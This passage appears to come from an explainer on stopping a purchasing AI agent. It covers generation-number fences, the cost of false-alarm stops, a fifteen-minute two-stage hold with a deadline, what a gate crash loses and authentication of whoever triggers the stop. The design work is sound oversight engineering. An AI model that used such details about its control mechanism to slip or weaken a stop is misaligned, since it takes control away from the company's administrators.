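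Stops will also happen by mistake. A fence is deliberately hard to reverse, because lowering the generation number would revive every old job at once. If an administrator stops the agent at 10:00 over a false alarm, with thirty legitimate jobs in the queue, the agent can resume under generation 8 within minutes, but someone has to review and resubmit the thirty jobs. If that takes a morning every time, people will hesitate to stop the agent again, even though the next alarm may be real.

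A two-stage stop reduces that cost. The gate first holds the agent's payments and orders for, say, fifteen minutes while someone investigates, then either releases them or puts up the fence. The hold needs a deadline, after which any action nobody has decided on is rejected. Khan tested a small program that does this. If the gate crashes, the held actions are lost, and the agent's software would have to submit them again. The company also has to authenticate whoever triggers the stop, as Khan's gate does for approvals, because otherwise a competitor could shut down the company's purchasing.
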